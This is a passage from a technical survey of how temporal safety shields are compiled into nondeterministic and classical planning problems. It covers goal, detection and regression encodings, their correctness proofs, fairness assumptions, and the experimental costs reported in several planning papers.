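The rule for *yesterday* does not depend on the action's outcome, because after any action "ψ one step ago" refers to the present state. The rule for *since* is the monitor's one-step rule moved forward by one position. It looks up the present value of ψ₁ S ψ₂ and regresses only ψ₁ and ψ₂. For *once*, the *since* rule reduces to next(ψ) ∨ val(O ψ), so a condition that has been true at some point stays on record whatever the agent does next.

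The encoding then adds next(φ) to an action's precondition once for every outcome of that action. The goal remains G. In the valve problem, the axioms give these results for the shield ¬open ∨ O passed, where all the conditions on the right refer to the state before the action:

| Outcome | `open` afterwards if … | O passed afterwards if … | Shield true afterwards if … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, passes | open | always | always |
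| Test, fails | open | O passed | ¬open ∨ O passed |
| Open | always | O passed | O passed |

Open therefore gets the precondition O passed, which the planner evaluates as `passed` ∨ `earlier`. The light does not have to be on when the agent opens the valve, so the planner may also open it after a successful test followed by a failed retest. Requiring `passed` to be true *after* the action would have made the problem unsolvable, because Open always turns `passed` off.

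The compilation gives the test action the precondition "true, and ¬open ∨ O passed", which is the shield's value in the current state. The shield is true in every state the planner can reach, so this precondition never blocks a test.

TCORE's precondition for open-valve was the single fluent `seen`, which a successful test made true in the same step. Here `earlier` lags one step behind, so the axiom has to combine it with `passed`. In exchange, the regression encoding can handle operators nested in any way, such as the rule that every opening requires a new test,

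(open ∧ ¬Y open) → Y(¬open S passed).

In the larger plant with a tank, the valve can also close again. After an action, ¬Y open will be true if the valve is closed now, and Y(¬open S passed) will be true if ¬open S passed is true now. Filling the tank and testing do not change `open`, and closing the valve makes it false, so after any of these actions the rule's left-hand side is false and the rule is satisfied. Only opening a closed valve makes the left-hand side true, so only open-valve gets a precondition that can block it. That precondition is ¬open S passed, which means the valve must have stayed closed since a successful test.

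An action is blocked if any of its outcomes would break the shield. If a failing test in the invented problem also opened the valve, regression through that outcome would give O passed, so the agent could test only if an earlier test had passed. Both actions would be unavailable in the initial state, and the problem would have no solution. This is correct, because the only way to get a first pass risks opening an untested valve. The detection encoding would allow the test, but the failing outcome would lead to a state with no available actions and an unmet goal. No strong or strong-cyclic solution can contain such a branch, so that encoding would have no solution either.

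The added preconditions cover every state that follows an action but not the initial state, which the compiler has to check separately. Suppose the valve is open at the start and no test has passed. The goal `open` is already true, so a planner could return a strategy that does nothing, and no precondition would be checked. The regression encoding therefore evaluates the shield in the initial state and, if it is false there, reports that the problem has no solution.

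Looking ahead requires a larger problem description. Counting "or" and "once" as operators, the shield ¬open ∨ O passed has five subformulas: `open`, ¬open, `passed`, O passed and the whole formula. The detection encoding needs one axiom for each. The regression encoding needs these five and another five for each of the three outcomes, twenty in all. The number of additional axioms is the number of subformulas in the shield multiplied by the total number of outcomes in the domain, so it grows even when a designer adds actions unrelated to the shield.

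### Counting the reachable states

A state is reachable if some sequence of applicable actions and possible outcomes leads to it from the initial state. For the valve problem, one can list the reachable states by hand. The goal encoding has the additional fluent `broken`, so it has two columns:

| State (`passed`, `open`, `earlier`) | Shield | Goal encoding, `broken` false | Goal encoding, `broken` true | Detection encoding | Regression encoding |
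|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | true | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 100 | true | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 001 | true | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 101 | true | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 011 | true | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 111 | true | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 010 | false | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 110 | true | no | yes | no | no |
| Reachable states | | 7 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

The goal encoding has 11 reachable states, the detection encoding 7 and the regression encoding 6. The detection encoding has one state that the regression encoding lacks, 010, where the untested valve has just opened. The goal encoding has the detection encoding's seven states, with `broken` false, and four more in which the planner continues after the violation.

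These counts include states the agent could reach after the goal. The agent can enter state 111 without a violation only by testing again once the valve is open. If the planner stops at every state that satisfies the encoded goal, state 111 drops out of each count, leaving 10, 6 and 5.

Bonassi and colleagues show that, for every problem, the regression encoding never has more reachable states than the detection encoding, which never has more than the goal encoding. In the detection encoding, only the last state of a trace can break the shield, so every reachable forbidden state is one step from a permitted one. The goal encoding lets a trace continue after it breaks the shield. Suppose a robot starts at one end of a corridor of 1,000 cells, moves one cell at a time, and has a shield that confines it to the first ten. The regression encoding has 10 reachable states. The detection encoding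 has 11, because the robot can step into the eleventh cell but go no further. In the goal encoding, the robot can move along the whole corridor with `broken` set to true, which adds 1,000 states for a total of 1,011.

The detection encoding reduces the number of states from 1,011 to 11 with one condition shared by all actions. The regression encoding removes the remaining fringe, which is only one more state, but needs separate axioms for every outcome to do so. The fringe can be wider in other domains, especially if many different actions could break the shield from each permitted state. Which encoding is faster depends on how quickly the planner evaluates axioms as well as on the number of states.

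### The same choice in deterministic planning

Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, 2025) built both kinds of check for classical planning with PDDL3 constraints. They wanted to avoid *grounding*, which replaces each general action with one copy for every combination of objects it could apply to. TCORE has to ground the problem before it can regress anything. In their block-stacking example, an action picks up a tower of two blocks, so grounding creates a copy for every ordered pair of blocks, or about 40,000 copies for 200 blocks.

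Their first compiler, LiftedTCORE, regresses formulas through the general action instead. For example, regressing "block 1 is on the table" through the action that puts down a block *b* gives "*b* is block 1, or block 1 is already on the table", a single formula that covers every value of *b*. Like the regression encoding, LiftedTCORE blocks any action that would violate a constraint and checks the initial state separately. Where regression leaves a formula unchanged, the compiler can skip updates that the action does not need.

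The other compiler, LCC, works without regression and resembles the detection encoding. It adds the same preconditions and effects to every action, lets the planner take a forbidden step, and then blocks every action after it. It also has to check the final state. Bonassi and colleagues do this by adding the shield's current value to the goal, because their axioms can compute it at once. LCC records what has happened with ordinary effects, which take place one step late, so it adds an action called `fin`, with the constraints among its preconditions, and the goal requires the plan to end with `fin`. Suppose the valve test always passes and the constraint is that a test must pass before the valve opens. After Open alone, the valve is open and no test has been recorded, so `fin` is not applicable and the plan cannot end. After Test and Open, `fin` is applicable and completes the plan.

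Because of the delay, LCC also needs an additional fluent for each *at-most-once* constraint, such as "the valve may be open during at most one unbroken stretch". LiftedTCORE detects in advance that an action would start a second stretch, whereas LCC detects the second stretch only after it has begun, so it has to record that the first one is over.

*When Automata Meet Streams* describes a setting in which compiling must be done without grounding. Some robot planners generate new objects while they search, so a compiler cannot list every copy of an action beforehand. The paper requires an encoding that lets these planners, too, avoid branches that violate the constraints.

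### Acting before the plan is complete

So far, the planner has had time to compute a complete strategy before the agent acts. A visit to 010 during the search is then harmless, because the valve opens only in the planner's model. The agent can carry out a solution to any of the three compiled problems without breaking the shield.

An agent that plans *online* acts before its planner has finished. It may search for a second, take the action that looks best so far, observe the result and search again. Under the detection encoding, Open is applicable in the initial state, so the agent might take it. The encoding would register the violation only after the real valve was open, and blocking all further actions then would not undo it. The goal encoding also allows Open in the initial state, and it does not block later actions. Bonassi and colleagues therefore consider regression necessary for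 online planning.

With the regression encoding, every applicable action leads to a state that satisfies the shield, whichever outcome occurs. Even an agent that picked applicable actions at random would never open an untested valve. An agent using the detection encoding could get similar protection by simulating every outcome of an action and evaluating the shield before taking it, but that would be a form of regression done at run time, outside the compiled problem.

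However, looking one step ahead does not ensure that the goal stays reachable. In the larger plant, where every opening requires a new test and there is power for only one test, the regression encoding lets the agent close the valve before it has filled the tank. A planner that completes its search finds that this is a dead end and fills the tank first. An online agent may close the valve before it discovers the dead end.

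An agent that gets stuck in this plant at least does no harm, because a planning state changes only when the agent acts. The level in the water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues changes every second. If a designer wrote the tank as a planning domain with one valve setting per second, regression would let the agent open the valve at 94 litres, just as a monitor would. Two seconds later the encoding might have to block both settings, but the real water would keep flowing. To act online in such a plant, the agent also needs the winning region of the safety game.

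## Why a plan for the compiled problem is safe and reaches its goal

An agent with a complete plan does not need the winning region of a safety game if nothing in the world changes until the agent acts. For each of their three encodings, Bonassi and colleagues prove that the shielded problem ⟨D, G, φ⟩ has a shield-compliant strong solution exactly when the compiled problem has a strong solution. They prove the same for strong-cyclic solutions.

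The proofs convert any solution of the compiled problem into a shield-compliant one, so a correct planner cannot return an unsafe strategy. They also convert every shield-compliant solution into a solution of the compiled problem. So if a planner proves that the compiled problem is unsolvable, rather than just running out of time, the shielded problem is unsolvable too.

### No safe solution is lost

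The proofs start from the one-to-one match between original and encoded traces, in which val(φ) always has the value of φ. Because two of the encodings change preconditions, Bonassi and colleagues state the match for *potential traces*, the state sequences possible if actions had no preconditions. As with the past-time encoding, each strategy for one problem has a counterpart for the other that takes the same actions. The rest of each proof shows that these actions are applicable and that the strategy stops in the right states.

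Let π be a shield-compliant solution of the original problem.

- **Goal encoding.** The preconditions are unchanged, so every action that π chooses is applicable. When π stops in a goal state, G is true and φ has been true of every prefix, so the encoded goal G ∧ H φ is true.
- **Detection encoding.** Suppose π chooses an action after a trace τ. The action's original precondition is true because π is a strategy for D. The added precondition val(φ) is true because τ is a prefix that π can produce. When π stops in a goal state, G and val(φ) are both true for the same reasons.
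- **Regression encoding.** Suppose π chose an action whose added precondition was false for some outcome. That outcome would lead to a state where φ is false. Since the outcome can occur, π could break the shield, which contradicts the assumption. The check of the initial state also succeeds, because the first state by itself is a prefix.

The argument for regression needs the lemma that next(ψ) is true before an outcome exactly when val(ψ) is true after it. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. For a fluent, the lemma holds because regression computes the condition under which the fluent will be true after the outcome. For *yesterday* and *since*, the rules for next use the same present values that the outcome stores in the added fluents, and the induction hypothesis covers the parts of the formula. The cases for "and" and "not" follow directly.

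### No unsafe solution is added

Let π be a solution of the compiled problem. Every compiled precondition includes the original one and every compiled goal includes G, so π is also a strategy for D that reaches G. For π to be safe, the shield must also hold in every state along the way.

In the regression encoding, the compiler checks that the initial state satisfies the shield, and each action's preconditions ensure that every outcome does too. By induction, every state that π can reach satisfies the shield. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes this as the typical way to prove a safety property, using an *invariant* that holds in all reachable states.

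In the detection encoding, every state in which π acts satisfies the shield because the action's precondition includes val(φ). If π is a strong-cyclic solution, it can stop only in a goal state, because it must succeed with probability 1 and any finite trace has a non-zero probability. The goal also includes val(φ), so the states in which π stops satisfy the shield too.

The goal encoding checks the shield only as part of the goal. If a finite trace ends with H φ true, φ was true at every position. But a strong-cyclic solution can also produce infinite traces, such as an endless series of failed tests. The shield must hold on these too, even though they never reach a state where the goal is checked. The short proof by Bonassi and colleagues does not address this case explicitly, but a probability argument covers it.

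Let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities of the outcomes in any prefix that π can produce. Each is greater than zero, so the prefix has a positive probability, p₁ · … · pₙ. If no continuation of the prefix reached the goal, π would fail with at least that probability. Some continuation must therefore reach the goal with H φ true, so φ was true throughout the prefix. The general requirement, which *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) calls *feasibility*, is that a fairness assumption may exclude infinite runs, but every finite run must have a fair continuation. A violation always happens after finitely many steps, so a fairness assumption that meets this requirement cannot exclude every run that contains it.

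### What fairness contributes

The small valve problem has no strong solution because the environment can make every test fail, and the shield then keeps the valve closed forever. Fairness excludes only this endless series of failures, so repeated testing is a strong-cyclic solution. If each test passes with probability *p*, the agent needs 1/*p* tests on average. The planner does not have to know *p*, because whether a strategy succeeds with probability 1 depends only on which outcomes are possible, as *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) explains.

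However, the probabilities must not fade over time. Suppose the tester wears out, so that test number *n* passes with probability 1/(*n* + 1)². Every test could still pass, but the probability that none ever does is

(1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/9) · (1 − 1/16) · … = 1/2.

The agent then has an even chance of testing forever. The valve stays closed in that case, so only the goal is lost.

Planning papers also use another assumption, which Aminof and colleagues call *state-action fairness*. If the agent takes an action in a state infinitely often, every outcome of that action must occur there infinitely often. For goals about the final state, they show that this is equivalent to stochastic fairness, but for goals about the whole trace it can give different answers. One of their examples has three states in a row, left, middle and right, and a single action. From either end the action leads to the middle,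 and from the middle it leads to either end. The goal is to be in the left state and to be there again two steps later. Consider the endless trace

left, middle, right, middle, left, middle, right, middle, …

Both outcomes from the middle state occur infinitely often, so the trace is state-action fair, but it never satisfies the goal. Under stochastic fairness, the agent satisfies the goal with probability 1, because after each visit to the left state it has a fixed chance of returning immediately.

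Compiling this goal adds a fluent that records whether the previous state was the left one, which splits the middle state in two. On the trace above, the agent always goes right from the middle state that follows a left one. The trace is therefore no longer state-action fair in the compiled domain, so a planner would ignore it and accept a strategy that does not solve the original problem. Stochastic fairness avoids this problem because the added fluents do not change the outcome probabilities. Aminof and colleagues identify three papers that incorrectly use such a reduction under state-action fairness. Bonassi and colleagues define their solutions with stochastic fairness.

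### Why planning needs no safety game

*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) treats a planning domain as the arena of a two-player game, in which the agent acts and the environment reacts. If the agent stops, the environment has nothing to react to, so an agent in a state that satisfies the shield can always stay safe by stopping.

This makes the winning region trivial. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) study policies that have to avoid a given set of fail states. They call a state *unsafe* if no policy starting there can guarantee avoiding the fail states. One of their algorithms computes the unsafe states backwards from the fail states, as in the water-tank game. Because their policies act forever, Schmalz and Jain add a self-loop, an action that changes nothing, wherever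 an agent may stop.

In a shielded planning problem, the fail states are the encoded states in which φ is false. The agent may stop in any other state, so every state that satisfies the shield would get a self-loop. Since the self-loop never leads to an unsafe state, the algorithm adds nothing to the fail states and finishes immediately. Checking the next state, as the regression encoding does, is therefore enough for safety, and the planner needs to look further ahead only to reach the goal.

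Stopping differs from waiting, however, because a wait action adds a state to the trace and updates the added fluents. Under the shield that requires a robot to be fully charged at least once in every four states, a robot that leaves its charger and waits breaks the rule in the fourth state after it was last fully charged. If it stops instead, the trace ends before the rule is broken, even though a real battery may continue to drain.

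### If the environment can move by itself

*Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) describes an underwater vehicle that takes samples while ships pass through the area. A ship that moves into the vehicle's cell destroys the vehicle, whether or not the vehicle acts. Suppose the shield requires the vehicle to remain intact. Regression through the vehicle's own actions alone would allow it to stop next to a ship, because stopping there does no damage, even though the ship could then run it over.

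Checking one ship movement ahead would not be enough either, because the vehicle might enter a narrow passage where it is safe for two more moves but can no longer get out of the way. Ruling this out requires the backward computation of a safety game, because staying put can now lead to an unsafe state. The vehicle would also have to finish in a cell that no ship can enter. *Synthesis with mandatory stop actions* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2021) requires the agent to make sure, before it stops, that its safety goal will continue to hold.

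A designer can add the environment's moves to the outcomes of the agent's actions, including a wait action. But if any subset of *k* independent events can occur after an action, the action may have 2ᵏ outcomes, or 1,024 for ten events. Chrpa and colleagues avoid most of this branching by moving the vehicle between *safe states*, which events alone cannot turn into dead ends. They connect these states by action sequences that work whichever events occur. Their model allows one round of independent events after each action. In *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events*, Chrpa and Karpas (2024) instead allow any finite sequence of events between two actions, since actions and events may take different amounts of time. They also point out that fairness may not hold in practice.

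An ordinary FOND planner can help solve the safety game. Schmalz and Jain add an artificial goal as a possible outcome of every action outside the fail states, and make the fail states impossible to leave. A policy that enters a fail state can then get stuck without reaching the artificial goal, so no strong-cyclic solution enters one. Fairness ensures that a policy that avoids all fail states eventually reaches the artificial goal. The original safety problem therefore has a safe policy exactly when the new problem has a strong-cyclic solution.

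### The one-way door

Compiling a shield into the problem can keep a goal reachable when adding the shield afterwards would make it unreachable. Suppose a robot in a lobby has to reach a laboratory. A one-way door leads from the lobby to a corridor, and the corridor leads to the laboratory. The only badge reader is in the lobby. The fluent `scanned` represents the reader's light, which comes on when the robot scans its badge and goes out when the robot leaves.

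| Action | Precondition | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| scan | robot in lobby | `scanned` becomes true |
| pass-door | robot in lobby | robot moves to corridor, `scanned` becomes false |
| enter-lab | robot in corridor | robot moves to laboratory |

The shield is lab → O scanned, which means that the robot may be in the laboratory only if it has scanned its badge.

A planner that ignores the shield returns the shortest plan, "pass-door, enter-lab". At run time, the shield allows pass-door because the robot is not yet in the laboratory. It then blocks enter-lab because the robot has not scanned its badge. The robot cannot return to the lobby, and a new search from the corridor finds no plan, so the robot obeys the rule but cannot reach its goal.

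The regression encoding adds the precondition O scanned to enter-lab, so the planner rejects the two-step plan and finds one that starts with a scan. The fluent "Y(O scanned)", or `earlier` for short, records the scan after the light has gone out:

| Position | Robot in | `scanned` | `earlier` | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lobby | F | F | scan |
| 1 | lobby | T | F | pass-door |
| 2 | corridor | F | T | enter-lab |
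| 3 | laboratory | F | T | none |

The other two encodings lead to the same plan. If the door opened both ways, the blocked robot could return to the lobby, scan its badge and try again, so compiling would only reduce the number of actions from five to three. Because the door is one-way, the blocked robot can't return, and without compiling it fails to reach its goal.

*OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) compares such mistakes to painting oneself into a corner. An agent avoids them by following a plan that covers every outcome, if one exists. If a scan could permanently break the badge reader, this problem would have no strong or strong-cyclic solution. A planner that completes its search would find this out before the robot left the lobby.

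### The plan carries its own monitor

In the corridor, the robot's sensors give the same readings whether or not it has scanned its badge. No sensor measures `earlier`, so the robot must track that fluent itself. Bonassi and colleagues turn the planner's table of actions into a controller whose memory consists of the added fluents. In each state, the controller uses the sensor readings and the stored fluents to look up an action in the table, and stops if it finds none. Before it acts, it updates the stored fluents as Havelund and Roşu's monitor would, so the monitor runs as part of the plan. The update is the same for every action and outcome, so the stored fluents stay correct even after an unexpected outcome.

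If the controller restarts in the corridor with all its added fluents set to false, it has no record of the scan, so the table gives it no action and the robot is stuck. The robot fails to reach its goal but does not violate the shield. Under Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file, send → ¬O read, a restart could lead to a violation, because the controller could lose its record of the reading and then send a message. The added fluents must therefore survive a restart.

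### Testing the assumptions

The proofs also assume that D lists every outcome. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023) gives the example of a robot that tries to move right but ends up in one of two other cells. If D omits these outcomes, both parts of the guarantee can fail, because the robot may land in a forbidden cell or in a state for which its table has no action. A monitor can detect an omitted outcome, but only after it has occurred. Unintended outcomes like these are too rare for their probabilities to be estimated accurately, so the 2023 method ignores them when planning towards the goal but includes them when checking safety. In FOND planning, however, the strategy must also reach the goal after rare outcomes.

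Listing an outcome that never occurs cannot make the shield unsafe, but it can prevent the agent from reaching its goal. The strategy may rely on that outcome and keep retrying an action that never produces it. The compiler may also block a useful action because that outcome would break the rule.

Full observation matters because a past formula can make a single sensor error permanent. Suppose a valve test passes one time in ten. The sensor always shows green after a pass, but it also shows green after one failure in a hundred. The agent tests until it sees green. On each attempt, a correct green has probability 0.1 and a false one has probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The first green is therefore false with probability 0.009/0.109, or about 8 per cent. After a false green, O passed stays true in the controller's memory, and the agent opens a valve that has not passed its test. It reaches its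 goal but violates the shield. Shields for partially observable environments, such as those of Ajdarów and colleagues, track all the states that the agent might be in.

A trace also leaves out whatever happens between two recorded states. Suppose the agent has an action `flush`, which briefly opens the valve and then closes it. The valve is closed in the states before and after the action, so the shield ¬open ∨ O passed allows the agent to flush an untested valve. The theorem still holds for the recorded states, and the agent still reaches its goal, but water has flowed through the untested valve. To prevent this, the designer can split `flush` into two actions, with a recorded state between them in which the valve is open. Alternatively, `flush` can set a fluent `flushed`, and the shield can become (open ∨ flushed) → O passed.

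Finally, the formula may not express what the designer meant. If the badge reader's light comes on for any badge, including an expired one, lab → O scanned lets a robot with an expired badge into the laboratory. The proofs still hold, but for a rule the designer didn't intend. A shield that is too strict is often easy to notice because the planner finds no solution or takes a strange detour, but one that is too permissive may produce a plan that looks normal. The designer can check for excessive permissiveness by giving the planner a case that the rule should forbid, such as a robot that starts with an expired badge and has no way to renew it. If the compiled problem has a solution, the shield is too weak.

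## What the encodings cost in planner experiments, 2024 to 2026

All three encodings give a correct strategy if the planner finishes, but it may run out of time or memory first. The goal encoding leaves the most states to search, and the regression encoding adds the most axioms. Bonassi and colleagues measured both kinds of overhead on 56 problems with uncertain outcomes. Later experiments with other compilers, all on problems without uncertain outcomes, show how overhead grows with the number of objects and constraints.

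### Four kinds of shield in three domains

In the first domain, which Bonassi and colleagues designed for the test, a robot moves between rooms, each a three-by-three grid of tiles, and cleans the dirty tiles. Each cleaning attempt uses one level of battery and may leave the tile dirty. The robot can recharge on certain tiles. In the second domain, an arm that can lift one or two blocks at a time has to put all the blocks of a tower on the table. In the third, a robot makes coffee in a kitchen and carries it to offices, but may spill it on the way.

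The shields are of four kinds:

- A *simple* shield restricts the current state. For the cleaning robot it is ¬charge(1), which means that the battery is not at level 1, so at least two levels must remain.
- A *precedence* shield fixes the order of subgoals. The formula clean(a) → Y O clean(b) means that tile a may be clean only if tile b was clean in an earlier state. One such formula for every pair of tiles forces a complete order.
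- A *precondition* shield allows an event only under some condition. In (outside ∧ Y at-exit) → room-clean, the left-hand side is true only when the robot has just stepped out of the room, so the robot may not leave before every tile in it is clean.
- An *interval* shield limits how long a condition may stay false, as in the rule that the robot must be fully charged at least once in every four states.

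The cleaning domain has six problems for each kind of shield. The blocks and coffee domains each have eight problems for each of two kinds. In the blocks domain, the simple shield forbids holding two blocks at once, and the precedence shield requires certain blocks to reach the table before others. In the coffee domain, the precondition shield forbids the robot from entering an office that already has its coffee, and the interval shield requires it to hold a mug at least once in every four states.

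The planner was myND, which supports both axioms and conditional effects. Bonassi and colleagues set it to look for strong-cyclic solutions and gave it 900 seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. myND chose where to search next using the hFF heuristic, which estimates the distance to the goal by ignoring effects that make facts false. Besides time, they counted expanded nodes, which are the search states whose successors the planner generated.

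### Detection solves the most problems

Each cell below lists the goal, detection and regression encodings in that order:

| Domain and shield (problems) | Solved | Average seconds | Average nodes expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, simple (6) | 6 / 6 / 5 | 101 / 24 / 106 | 3,407 / 746 / 560 |
| Cleaning, precedence (6) | 4 / 6 / 6 | 52 / 14 / 37 | 2,851 / 462 / 359 |
| Cleaning, precondition (6) | 4 / 6 / 4 | 93 / 19 / 156 | 2,954 / 673 / 643 |
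| Cleaning, interval (6) | 4 / 6 / 6 | 235 / 13 / 82 | 6,228 / 900 / 668 |
| Blocks, simple (8) | 2 / 8 / 8 | 3.3 / 2.0 / 24 | 298 / 6 / 6 |
| Blocks, precedence (8) | 0 / 4 / 5 | – / 4.1 / 48 | – / 11.5 / 11.3 |
| Coffee, precondition (8) | 5 / 8 / 6 | 43 / 6.9 / 89 | 3,416 / 663 / 698 |
| Coffee, interval (8) | 6 / 8 / 7 | 39 / 9.2 / 61 | 2,668 / 1,055 / 682 |
| Total (56) | 31 / 52 / 47 | | |

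The detection encoding solved every problem that the goal encoding solved, and 21 more. It was the fastest in every row. The strategies were about the same size under all three encodings.

Bonassi and colleagues write that detection expands on average one to two orders of magnitude fewer nodes than the goal encoding, but their averages show a smaller difference in most rows. The goal encoding expanded 2.5 times as many nodes for the coffee robot's interval shield, between 4 and 7 times as many in five other rows, and 50 times as many for blocks with the simple shield, where it solved only two problems.

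The averages may understate the gap on harder problems, because they appear to include only problems that every encoding solved. In the first row, for example, detection solved six problems and regression solved five. Detection's unrounded average is 746.20 nodes, which is possible for an average of five whole numbers but not of six.

### Fewer nodes, but more axioms

The regression encoding expanded fewer nodes than detection in six of the eight rows, yet it took between 2.6 and 13 times as long. On the blocks problems with the simple shield, the planner expanded six nodes on average under either encoding, but needed 2 seconds with detection and 24 with regression. Almost all of the extra time must therefore come from preparing the problem and processing each node.

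Detection added 41 axioms on average, according to myND's logs. For regression, Bonassi and colleagues report "on average" up to 17,332, which could be a mean or a maximum. A large number is expected, because regression adds axioms for every outcome and grounding makes many copies of each action. The planner has to process all these axioms before the search and evaluate them during it. Regression saves little in return, since detection already stops one step after a violation.

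For the coffee robot's precondition shield, regression expanded more nodes than detection, 698 against 663. This is consistent with the proof that regression leaves no more reachable states, because a planner visits only some of those states, and the additional preconditions can change the heuristic's estimates and lead the search to different ones.

Regression solved more problems than detection in only one row, blocks with precedence shields, by five to four. On the four problems that both solved, regression expanded almost the same number of nodes but took twelve times as long, so one extra success is weak evidence of an advantage. Regression does better than the goal encoding on larger problems. The goal encoding had solved more problems until about 46 seconds, when regression overtook it.

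### One planner and small problems

All the results come from myND, so they do not separate the effect of the encodings from the effect of how myND handles axioms. A planner that evaluated axioms faster could narrow the gap between detection and regression. Some other planners could not read the compiled problems. *FONDANT* (2026), for example, describes a FOND planner whose actions have only plain preconditions and add and delete lists, without axioms or conditional effects.

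*Automated planning with ontologies under coherence update semantics (Extended Version)* (2025) cites a 2005 result by Sylvie Thiébaux, Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel that no general method can remove axioms without making either the problem or its plans grow faster than any polynomial. Shield axioms are a special case, and removing them can cause less growth. The version of Plan4Past for the planner PRP replaced them with ordinary formulas, with at most quadratic growth.

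The problems are also small. The average strategy for the blocks problems with the simple shield has six entries, and no row in the results table averages more than 95 entries. Bonassi and colleagues wrote the shields themselves. They did not time the planner without a shield, so the test compares three ways of adding a shield but does not measure how much planning time a shield adds.

The experiment also did not include the simpler alternative of planning without the shield and blocking forbidden actions at run time. It therefore does not show how often a blocked agent would get stuck in the three domains, or whether compiled planning would take less time than blocked actions and replanning.

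### Compiling without listing every action

Many of the axioms that regression produces come from copies of the same action. In November 2025, Mantenoglou and colleagues tested two compilers they had built to avoid these copies in classical planning. LiftedTCORE uses regression to look ahead, while LCC detects a violation one step after it occurs. Both accept the same five PDDL3 constraints as TCORE, but not arbitrary past formulas.

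The researchers generated 280 problems from the seven domains of the 2023 planning competition. To make sure the constraints mattered, they computed a shortest plan without constraints, then added constraints that this plan would violate. They kept a problem only if its new shortest plan was longer. In one domain, a robot slides across a board until it hits a wall or another robot. In one problem from that domain, the original plan took two moves, and the robot stopped in a certain square after the first. Forbidding the robot to be in that square raised the minimum to four moves.

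Half of the problems have constraints about named objects, such as "robot 3 is never in this square". The other half use quantifiers, as in "no robot is ever in this square". The planner LAMA had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes per problem. LTL-C is Baier and McIlraith's automaton-based compiler in a version that also avoids copying actions:

| | LCC | LiftedTCORE | TCORE | LTL-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
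| Solved, named objects (140) | 133 | 133 | 132 | 91 |
| Solved, quantifiers (140) | 113 | 105 | 113 | 67 |
| Actions after compiling, named objects (average) | 8 | 7 | about 21,000 | – |
| Seconds to compile, named objects (average) | 0.003 | 0.023 | 4.5 | – |

LTL-C could not process two of the domains, which contain 80 of the problems. Of the other 200 problems, LTL-C solved 158, LCC and TCORE each solved 173, and LiftedTCORE solved 165.

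The new compilers made the problems thousands of times smaller but hardly changed how many LAMA solved. LAMA copies the actions itself before it searches, so a smaller input only postpones that work. Mantenoglou and colleagues expect a greater benefit with planners that never make these copies, but such planners still have limited support for complex preconditions and conditional effects.

Looking ahead hindered the planner less here than in the 2024 experiment. Of the 234 problems that LAMA solved with both new compilers, it was faster with LiftedTCORE on 161. Regression through a handful of general actions adds few formulas, so the smaller search usually saves more time than they add. Quantifiers make the formulas longer. The largest formula in each problem had 26 atomic conditions on average with LiftedTCORE and 18 with LCC, and LiftedTCORE solved eight fewer problems than LCC.

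These problems contain few constraints, an average of one each (the counts by type add up to 280). When Mantenoglou and colleagues tested the compilers on TCORE's 2021 benchmark, where some problems have hundreds of constraints, the results reversed. In the three domains that all four compilers could process, TCORE solved 194 problems, LTL-C 137, LCC 49 and LiftedTCORE 39. A general action must include the conditions for every constraint that any of its copies could affect, so its preconditions and effects become very large, and LAMA often ran out of memory before the search began. TCORE changes only the copies relevant to each constraint.

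LTL-C performed better than the two new compilers because it uses axioms, which break a long formula into short named parts. Axioms were the main source of overhead in regression in 2024, but here they kept the actions small enough for the planner to process.

### Robots that generate objects while planning

Some robot planners have no complete list of objects to copy actions for. PDDLStream, which plans a robot's tasks and movements together, generates grasps, positions and trajectories on demand using procedures called *streams*. It first finds a plan with placeholders for these values, then calls the streams to fill them in. If the streams cannot do so, it searches for another plan.

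In August 2026, Sayem Nazmuz Zaman and Cyrus Neary presented SAM-TD, a compiler for this setting, in *When Automata Meet Streams*. Like Baier and McIlraith's compiler, SAM-TD turns each LTLf constraint into an automaton and uses regression to add the automaton's transitions to the general actions as conditional effects. PDDLStream cannot test whether two objects are equal, so for each object named in a constraint, SAM-TD adds a fact that is true only of that object.

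A fluent called `Valid` records whether the constraints can still be satisfied. It starts true, and the goal requires it to be true. Any action that makes a constraint impossible to satisfy also makes `Valid` false, and no action makes it true again. The heuristic hFF then gives an infinite distance to the goal, even though it ignores effects that make facts false, so the planner can drop the branch before generating trajectories.

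SAM-TD accepts any LTLf constraint about task-level facts, such as whether the robot has placed a block. A constraint can require that something eventually happen, but it cannot refer directly to the facts that streams produce about grasps and trajectories. SAM-TD handles only actions with a single outcome. Forbidden actions remain applicable, so it has the same weakness as the detection encoding if a robot acts before its plan is complete.

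Zaman and Neary tested SAM-TD on simulated kitchen, tabletop and sorting tasks, adding constraints one at a time. One kitchen constraint requires the robot to fill a cup before scooping sugar. In a harder series, every constraint ruled out the plan the robot would have followed without constraints, for instance by requiring two of its steps in reverse order. Each additional constraint increased compilation time by roughly 30 to 80 milliseconds. Most of the total time went into copying the general actions for particular objects, which the planner must repeat whenever the streams cannot complete a plan. The time spent on search and on generating values stayed roughly constant.

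In another experiment, Zaman and Neary removed `Valid` and put the regressed checks into the preconditions, so that forbidden actions were inapplicable. This version soon ran out of time in the kitchen and on the tabletop. In the sorting area, it used up its 3 gigabytes of memory at 15 constraints, before planning started. The software that prepares problems for the planner splits an action into separate actions when its precondition contains alternatives. If *m* constraints have up to *d* alternatives each, one action can become *dᵐ* actions, or 59,049 for ten constraints with three alternatives each. The regression encoding of Bonassi and colleagues avoids this multiplication because its preconditions refer only to facts computed by axioms. This is a reason to accept the thousands of axioms if forbidden actions must be inapplicable.

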